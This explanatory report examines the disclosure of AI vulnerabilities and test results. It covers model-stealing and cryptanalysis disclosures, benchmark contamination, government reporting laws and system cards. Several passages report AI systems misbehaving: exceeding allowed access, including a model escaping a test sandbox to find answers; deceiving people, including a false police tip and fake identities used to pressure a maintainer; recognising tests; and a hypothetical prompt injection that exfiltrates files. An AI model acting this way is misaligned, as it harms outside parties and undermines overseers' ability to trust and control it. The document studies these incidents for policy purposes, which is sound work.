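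The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. They had a working attack in November 2023 and notified the services they knew were vulnerable in December. After a 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its service to make the attack harder, and OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024. The researchers then published their paper.

The researchers also agreed with OpenAI on what they would do and reveal. OpenAI gave permission before they extracted anything from its models and later confirmed their measurements. The researchers deleted the extracted data. They published the widths of older models that OpenAI had retired, but withheld those of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. They estimated the cost of extracting GPT-3.5's final layer but did not extract it.

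Readers lost little from these omissions because the paper explained the method in full and tested it on open models whose widths anyone could look up. The attack's estimate of the width was exact or off by one for five of the six. Other researchers can use the same approach when a flaw affects both open and closed models, as long as publishing the method doesn't endanger the open models' users.

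The new defenses made the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues still favored publication because the flaw existed whether or not they reported it, and another group had discovered it at about the same time. They also saw no immediate practical harm in someone learning a single layer. This last argument would be weaker if the flaw exposed customers' conversations.

OpenAI's request to withhold GPT-3.5's width mainly protected a commercial secret. Agreeing to it was reasonable in exchange for permission to run the test, but a finder with no obligation to the company could refuse a similar request. Most finders would also have less influence than this team, which included several people from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI.

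### HAWK

HAWK was a proposed digital signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard, but nobody had deployed it. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published a paper and working code for an attack that its Mythos Preview model had found. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June.

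The code works only on HAWK-256, a deliberately small version that the designers offered as a target. The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported an expected running time of under four hours on a 96-core server. Attacking the larger versions intended for real use remained impractical. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process on July 29, because the obvious repairs would have made it uncompetitive.

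Publishing everything put no users at risk, and it let anyone check the result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that readers can run the code and see it recover keys and sign messages. But full publication doesn't make every finding easy to verify. Anthropic's other result that day was a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. The complete attack is far too slow to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

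Keeping the HAWK attack secret might not have achieved much. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that earlier attacks had come very close and that a person reached similar results later the same week. The later result is weaker evidence of independent discovery if that person had already seen Anthropic's paper. Ducas also says that the final step is often easier for someone who knows where they want to go. This is a reason for caution about announcing even the general type of an attack.

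The decision would be much harder if a model found a practical attack on encryption that people already use. Anthropic asks how researchers should respond in that case, but says the answer needs input from academia, government and industry. If the attack broke a signature scheme, the finder could forge a signature for a public test key, which would prove the claim without revealing the method. Users could then start moving to another scheme, although attackers would also learn that an attack exists.

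### How publishing a test can spoil it

Publishing an evaluation can also make its results less reliable, even when its questions are harmless. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a problem researchers call *contamination*, a later model may score well by reproducing memorized answers.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four models that had completed only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public programming test, and their official solutions. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%. When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE fell from first place to last, and its average over 20 tests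 dropped from 85 to 69. This adjustment may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them.

Developers often use software to select high-quality training text, which can make contamination worse because test questions tend to look like high-quality text. *Gaperon* (2025) calculates that if a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, one common filter can make a leaked test item about 20 times as likely to appear in training.

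Publishing a test's results can also make later evaluations less reliable if the results end up in a model's training data. Anthropic found that the training data for Claude Opus 4 contained about 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment, without the instructions that explained the experiment's fictional setting. Early versions of the model sometimes referred to a fictional chicken company from the experiment as if it were real. Anthropic largely corrected this, but could no longer rely on related evaluations of that model.

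Test makers usually protect a test by publishing some questions for practice and keeping others private for scoring. MLCommons does this with its general safety test, which has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language. Readers have to trust whoever runs the private part. Evaluators who test a closed model have to send the private questions to the developer's servers, so they need an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions for training.

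*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that keeping a test private prevents only one of five kinds of contamination, in which the questions enter the training data. A private medical test built from published case reports can still be compromised because the model may have read the reports. A model may also have learned the outcome of an event it is asked to predict, or learned a familiar pattern of question without learning the intended skill. Finally, it may find the answers while taking the test. In August 2026, Chivers wrote in Semafor that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped the confines of a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online. Evaluators therefore have to protect the questions and also check what the model did during each test.

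A *canary string* is a unique series of characters that evaluators place in test material so that developers can find it and exclude it from training. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the material or something quoting it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, popularized the practice in 2022. *Reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string.

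A model may have learned the canary string without seeing the test questions, because people also include the string in articles about testing. This weakens the inference in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that Google probably trained on a broad set of test data. Google filters by looking for the text of test questions rather than for canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this approach because it also catches copies that lack the string. It could still miss discussions that don't quote the questions, so using both methods would be safer. Neither method helps if a developer deliberately trains on the questions to raise its scores. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes this limit for canary strings.

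*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes publishing tests in a form that evaluators can use but models can't learn from. Until that is practical, evaluators can publish their procedure and a few sample questions, mark them with a canary string, and write new questions for later tests. Even small changes can expose an inflated score. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% on 89 familiar programming tasks to 68% on altered versions, although some of the altered tasks may have been harder.

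## Notifying governments before or alongside publication

A developer may have to notify a government before it has decided how much to tell the public. Since September 11, 2026, companies that sell software in the EU have had 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. California, China and South Korea set their own deadlines, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Nearly all of these duties fall on companies, so the London researcher can publish her jailbreak without telling any of these authorities. Chinese rules, however, also limit what individuals may publish and whom they may tell abroad.

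### The duties compared

| Law and start date | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the report become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, September 11, 2026 | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No, but the maker must inform affected users |
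| The same act and date | The same makers | A severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month | The same bodies | The same rule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, December 2027 for most | Providers of those systems | Death, serious harm, a breach of fundamental rights or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority | No |
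| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models, August 2, 2025 | Providers of those models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53, January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | Only anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 |
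| New York's RAISE Act, January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only in summary |
| China's network product rules, September 1, 2021 | Providers of network products | Any vulnerability in their product | 2 days | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | No |
| South Korea's Network Act, 24-hour rule since August 2024 | Online service providers | A cyber intrusion | 24 hours | Science ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency | No |

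The deadlines run from when a company learns of a problem, so a company that discovers an attack months late can still report it on time. A company that breaks the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

South Korea's duty to report intrusions comes from its general law on online services. A jailbreak typed into the user's own account is unlikely to count as an intrusion, and a dangerous test result wouldn't count. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to manage risks and show the science ministry how they do it, but sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. Japan has no general duty to report AI flaws. People who find software vulnerabilities can report them to its Information-technology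 Promotion Agency, and JPCERT/CC then contacts the vendor.

### What counts as an exploited vulnerability in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware together with the remote processing they depend on, so it covers an AI agent installed on a laptop even if the model runs on the developer's servers. A chatbot available only through a website is harder to classify and may fall outside the act. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organizations that support open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they help develop the product.

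The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability once credible evidence shows that someone acting maliciously has used it against a system whose owner hadn't agreed to this, under the definition in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*. The manufacturer does not have to report a vulnerability it finds and fixes before anyone exploits it. Reports are filed through a single online platform. They go to the response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and normally to ENISA at the same time, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. That team then alerts its counterparts wherever the product is sold, though it can delay the alert in exceptional circumstances.

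The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that the reporting period starts when a company learns of an attack, whether through its own discovery, a customer's complaint or a news story. It adds that the duty to report continues after the company stops supporting a product. A researcher's report can also start the period if it includes evidence of real attacks. The leaked file that the London researcher found wouldn't start it on its own, because she isn't a malicious actor.

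A jailbreak doesn't fit this definition well. If a criminal uses one to make a chatbot write malware, a lawyer could argue that the criminal exploited the developer's system without permission. But the act mainly protects data and functions from attack, and the chatbot's own may be intact. The law is too new for courts to have settled the point. A prompt injection that steals users' files fits much more clearly once attackers use it. An evaluation showing that a model could help someone build a weapon isn't reportable, since nobody has exploited anything.

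### When the EU AI Act requires a report

The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for the largest general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or operate as part of a medical device. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028.

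The duty for the largest models already applies. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the initial report:

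- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment

The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

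A jailbreak is reportable only if it contributes to one of these harms. If attackers use a jailbroken model to shut down part of a power grid, its provider has two days to report once it has good reason to suspect the model was involved. A researcher's demonstration that the model would have answered the attackers' questions is not, by itself, a serious incident. Providers must separately document dangerous test results under the rules on safety reports.

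### What California and New York count as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

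Finding a jailbreak therefore doesn't trigger a report, nor does a test result showing that a model could help with a biological attack. California may still learn of the test result, because developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must regularly send the state government summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models.

The definition also leaves out some conduct that most people would want a government to know about. In summer 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person into approving its attempts to install malware, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the model on a simulated network, but the person was real and maintained software on GitHub. California's clause on deception wouldn't cover this because the model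 deceived an outsider rather than Anthropic.

New York adopted the RAISE Act in December 2025, then amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, but the act also defines incidents so narrowly that most jailbreaks and dangerous test results won't qualify.

### China's limits on publishing and sharing

Under Article 7 of China's 2021 rules, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its network product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must describe the flaw's technical characteristics and how widely it could do harm. The duty applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw, so the Chinese government can learn of vulnerabilities that no attacker has found.

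Article 9 restricts anyone who publishes vulnerabilities, including individuals. They may not:

- publish before the provider has a patch, unless they have consulted the provider and the industry and public security ministries have assessed the case
- publish tools made for exploiting the vulnerability
- exaggerate the danger
- publish during major national events without the public security ministry's consent
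- give unpublished details to a foreign organization or individual other than the product's provider

The last rule keeps Chinese researchers from using much of the system for sharing reports. A researcher in Beijing who finds a data leak in an American company's AI agent may tell that company, but not CERT/CC or a foreign database. If the leak also affects a rival's agent, the researcher may tell the rival too, because it provides the affected product, but can't ask a foreign coordinator to find out who else is affected.

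It is unclear whether these restrictions apply to jailbreaks, because the rules cover hardware and software but don't specify whether a model answering a forbidden question counts as a security vulnerability. A prompt injection that steals data would be hard to exclude. A capability measurement is not itself a vulnerability, but publishing the prompts behind it could be risky for a researcher in China.

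The ministry has expected prompt notice even from companies that didn't make the affected product. In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, to the foundation that maintains it. The ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks later and suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't notified it promptly.

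### Gold Eagle's voluntary route

The United States has no comparable general duty to report software vulnerabilities to the government. Instead, it has created a voluntary clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for the many vulnerabilities that AI is finding in ordinary software. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. The Treasury, the Department of War and the US cybersecurity agency CISA run it with AI developers, open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure.

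The participants can use Gold Eagle to divide up scanning work so that they don't all search the same program. They can also submit what their models find. Gold Eagle validates each finding, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. It then passes confirmed vulnerabilities to vendors and system operators through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to discuss unpublished vulnerabilities with finders and vendors. A legal analysis on Mondaq quotes CISA's advice to keep reporting traditional vulnerabilities directly through VINCE. Companies must also keep using the existing channels to report active attacks.

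Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which operates CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that reports enter through VINCE, AI-assisted software analyzes and ranks them, and CERT/CC staff receive those that may need coordinated disclosure. Finders can report anonymously, according to the law firm Steptoe, but they must leave their contact details if they want to take part in the discussions with vendors.

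The government has published little about how Gold Eagle decides that a finding is real or that two reports concern the same bug. But Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said in October that he needs proof of a vulnerability's impact before telling anyone to act, and that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Finders should therefore include a working demonstration, the affected version and the exact code at fault. These details also make duplicates easier to recognize.

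Gazlay said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts to keep up. She told Cybersecurity Dive that coordinating scans works only for those who join, because researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like. But she thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked findings before they reached maintainers. Curl's developers needed that help with Anthropic's reports.

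Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the security firm Corridor, sees no need for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. He would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress already gave the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks people who find vulnerabilities will still report them to the maintainer first and use the clearinghouse for problems that need national coordination. His view fits Gold Eagle's design, which gives it no power to order patches.

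The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields businesses from some lawsuits when they share information about threats, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A company should confirm that Congress has renewed the act, or get equivalent protection in a contract, before sending in anything sensitive.

Gold Eagle wasn't designed for jailbreaks or evaluation results. The administration is planning a separate system through which AI developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Department of War, is designing it, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

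### Can governments be trusted with unpatched flaws?

Governments can use an early report in ways a vendor can't. A response team can warn hospitals and power companies to disconnect a product before a patch exists. It may also recognize the attackers from an earlier case, and can tell which of several urgent flaws threatens the most important systems. For a product sold in all 27 EU countries, one report through the EU's platform is also faster than 27 separate warnings.

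But governments also break into computers, and unpatched vulnerabilities help them do it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Windows secret for years and built an attack tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. The NSA lost control of the tool, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw. In May, criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers, many of which still lacked the patch.

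Later that year, the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under which several agencies decide together whether the government should disclose a new vulnerability or keep it for spying and law enforcement. Defenders take part in the process, but outsiders can't see most of the decisions.

The order that created Gold Eagle involves the NSA, according to *Policy Pulse*. The White House's launch announcement contains no promise that agencies will not exploit what companies report. Using the clearinghouse is voluntary, so a finder worried about this can still report directly to the vendor.

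China's rules don't allow that choice. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how companies' mandatory reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service. A year earlier, Microsoft had suggested that the rules probably explained Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that any particular attack began with a company's report.

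In October 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, more than 50 security experts warned that governments could use the vulnerability reports it would require for intelligence or surveillance, and that many people would have access to a list of unpatched flaws. The final law lets a national cybersecurity team delay passing a report to other countries. This limits the report's spread but doesn't stop the first country's government from misusing it.

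The EU's rule is still easier to defend than China's. It applies only after attackers have started exploiting a flaw, when the flaw is no longer fully secret and users need protection. Under China's rule, the government also learns of flaws that may otherwise be secret. The EU could reduce the remaining danger by forbidding intelligence agencies to use the reports.

Even a government with good intentions has to keep the reports it receives safe. Moussouris asked Cybersecurity Dive why anyone would "hack [more than a thousand] open-source projects" when one database holds all their flaws. In November 2026, hackers broke into systems at the Treasury, the FBI and the CIA, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. The Treasury breach involved its financial-crime bureau, and nobody has reported that the attackers reached Gold Eagle. But the Treasury helps run that clearinghouse,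 so the breach is a good reason to send only the details the clearinghouse's analysts need.

### A flaw exploited in California, the EU and China

A hypothetical San Francisco company sells an AI agent as a desktop program in California and the EU, and in China through a subsidiary. It trained the underlying model with enough computing power to meet both the Californian and EU thresholds, and it follows the EU's code of practice. At 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, its staff confirm that criminals are hiding instructions on web pages. When the agent reads one of these pages, it sends the user's files to the criminals.

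The company should begin by switching off the agent's ability to send files, which it can do for every user at once. Then it faces these deadlines, all in San Francisco time:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| Monday, 1 p.m. | A report to the local cyberspace regulator in China, if the attack there is serious enough |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | An early warning through the EU platform |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | A vulnerability report to China's industry ministry |
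| Thursday, 9 a.m. | The fuller EU notification, and a separate notice to a data protection authority if the leak puts people at risk |
| Saturday, January 16 | A report to the EU's AI Office, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model |
| Monday, January 25 | The final EU vulnerability report, if the company switched off the feature on January 11 |
| Tuesday, January 26 | A report to California, if the attack meets SB 53's definition |

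The four-hour deadline comes from separate Chinese rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025. It applies to most network operators when an incident reaches the official level of "relatively major", a level that depends partly on how many people's data has leaked.

The company and many of the victims are in California, but the state will probably receive no report because stolen files don't amount to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The state's ordinary data breach law may still require the company to tell the people affected.

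The company should plan the Chinese and European reports together. The EU's early warning can be brief, and the company can wait until Thursday to describe the attack in general terms, but China's ministry is entitled to technical details on Wednesday. If the company has blocked the attack everywhere by then, those details will be much less useful to anyone who might misuse them. If it can't, for instance because some customers run the agent on their own servers, it should warn those customers before it files the Chinese report.

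Staff at the Chinese subsidiary may share what they know with the parent company, which is the product's provider, but not with foreign governments. Employees outside China should therefore investigate the attack independently and write the EU report from their own evidence.

The company must also tell affected users in the EU about the vulnerability and how to protect themselves, which it can do without revealing the hidden instructions. It can give customers most of what they need by saying that it has turned off file sharing because criminals were abusing it, and by explaining how to check for stolen files.

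### Anthropic's October 2026 report

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description", but the page described no suspect. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen websites. The company had told it not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

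The Philadelphia police website marked an AI model's false homicide tip as spam, so investigators never saw it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the department on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Anthropic described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after telling the police. The models had also exploited a flaw to run commands on a university's server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. One model submitted a sensitive government form on a live website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported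 that, according to the State Department, an Anthropic test model had sent it 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications.

None of the AI and vulnerability laws compared above clearly required Anthropic to report the tip or the applications. Nobody died or was injured, so California's definition didn't apply. The events happened in the United States and caused none of the serious harms listed in the EU AI Act. No attacker had exploited a vulnerability in Anthropic's product, which rules out the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited flaws. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which fairly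 describes their results on the facts known so far.

The police department, by contrast, objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a witness. If the spam filter had missed the tip, detectives might have spent time on it, with no way to know that it came from a company's test. An organization that has to deal with the consequences of an incident cares little whether the incident is serious enough to fall under a statute.

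The dates also show that a reporting deadline can do little about late detection. The call to the police came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. The remaining nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline, if the tip had counted, but missed New York's 72-hour deadline. Anthropic could have sent the department a short message on September 29 and a full account later.

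On October 9, the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders didn't explain in their statement how the government would enforce this. According to Stan, the task force discussed no new laws or rules when it met the following week. Its demand is therefore political pressure rather than an existing legal duty, although companies that depend on government contracts or approval have good reason to comply.

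On October 16, the US standards agency NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. The guidance asks companies to share such incidents and near misses with the government, and to tell the public as early as feasible. The visa applications fit this definition well. The false tip is a less certain fit because Anthropic's instructions allowed the model to submit forms, though they surely implied a ban on inventing evidence for the police.

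The task force also wanted "immediate and full transparency" toward the affected organizations and the public. Those aims can conflict. Anthropic withheld most names, partly because the organizations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That was sensible for the university, since anyone might have attacked its server in the same way, but less necessary for the police website, where the model had only filled in a public form and the police announced the incident themselves. A developer can meet most of the task force's demand by telling the affected organization immediately, then publishing a description that leaves out any weakness still open to attack.

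Several writers want a legal duty that covers such cases. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that recent failures came from badly built test environments, that long-standing security standards could have prevented them, and that Congress could create a reporting system. A duty based on California's harm threshold would miss these incidents, while a duty to report every odd action by a model would give officials too many trivial reports. It would be more workable to require reports when a model takes an unauthorized action on someone else's system, with quick notice to the owner and a later summary to the government.

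Even that duty would depend on companies looking for incidents, because under a deadline that runs from discovery, a company that never searched would have nothing to report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organizations' systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, because it didn't include the transcript of that test. Anthropic found that case in August, while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR, and then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts.

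## Publishing the test results of developers and government institutes

Outsiders depend on developers for most test results. Similarly, they know how often Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems only because the company searched its own records and published the count. A developer usually picks the tests, runs them and decides how to describe the results, although California has required the largest developers to publish a summary since January 2026. Government institutes also run tests but publish only some of their findings.

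### What system cards and risk reports contain

A system card describes one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers a single model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and refuses some tasks in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos will do for approved organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the card for their successors, including whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, how well it hacks, how well its safeguards hold and how it copes with prompt injection.

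A risk report covers a company's models and practices as a whole. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) says Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages and covers three dangers: misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The sabotage chapter of the February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), explains how a model could cause harm, names the models concerned, and supports a series of claims with evidence that includes experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests.

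A risk report can reveal problems that testing a model would miss. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that stop its models from helping to build biological weapons, which lasted until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming facts it didn't have to disclose.

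### How to check a reported result

| What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | A result for Mythos doesn't show what a Fable user can do |
| Tools and effort | A model may do much better with a search tool or more time to reason |
| Number of trials | A model can succeed once by luck |
| Uncertainty | A small difference between two models may be chance |
| Comparison with people | A score of 60% means little unless readers know how experts do on the same tasks |
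| Results left out | A developer can run twenty tests and publish the flattering ones |

Anthropic corrected a result in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, and listed the correction at the front of the card so readers can see what changed. Fable 5 had done best at "high" effort, not "max", on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. A developer that tests only the highest effort setting could therefore underestimate its model.

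Comparisons with people can also be hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, the expert trials in the version 5.2 card had 16 participants each, and Anthropic did not say what number would have triggered its threshold. In a group that small, one or two unusually good participants can change the result. Without a number fixed beforehand, the company can decide afterwards what the result means.

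A test of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how to apply the other checks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model from reaching other systems. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

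A rate of 3.1% in 1,800 scenarios is about 56 escapes. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.4% to 4.0%. The figure for Opus 5.5 is well inside that range, so this test gives no reason to think Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5. The fall from 21% is far too large to be due to chance. The interval should be wider if many scenarios are variations on a few situations, because the model's behavior in one would predict its behavior in the others.

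The 3.1% may overstate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary work, because few ordinary tasks are impossible to finish without breaking out of a sandbox. But it may also be too low. Mythos 5.2 may have left some passwords alone because it recognized a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behavior harder to predict.

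Anthropic could give separate escape rates for scenarios with and without voiced suspicion, though these wouldn't be conclusive, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Readers also need to know whether the 3.1% includes failed attempts, how much effort Anthropic allowed and how many times it ran each scenario, but Help Net Security's summary gives none of these details. Anthropic could also compare the model with people by giving contractors the same impossible tasks and counting how many use a password they happen to find.

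In Anthropic's hacking evaluation, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Because the vulnerabilities were public, both models may have seen them in training, which would raise their scores. The most informative score would cover only vulnerabilities published after the model's training data ends.

Developers can make a test look less artificial by using real work. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers also need the actual counts, because a fall from 2,000 flags to 1,000 leaves a much bigger problem than a fall from 20 to 10. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment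 tests can show.

### What developers must publish

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will take a similar approach. In the EU, developers that follow the code of practice send the AI Office a much more detailed document, called a Model Report.

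| | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the main document | The public | The AI Office |
| What the public sees | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results | A summary of the Model Report, where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Detail about each test | Whatever the developer puts in its summary | Methods, results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs |
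| What the developer may keep from the public | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

A developer can meet the American requirements without reporting the number of trials or the uncertainty in its results. If it removes information from a report required by California's SB 53, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

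The EU code sets a higher standard for the tests themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* points out that developers must show their evaluations have internal validity (the result doesn't come from a mistake in the test), external validity (it holds in real use) and reproducibility (someone else can get it again). The public can't compare a developer's conclusions with the sample outputs, as the AI Office can, so it has to trust the office to notice a weak test and act on it.

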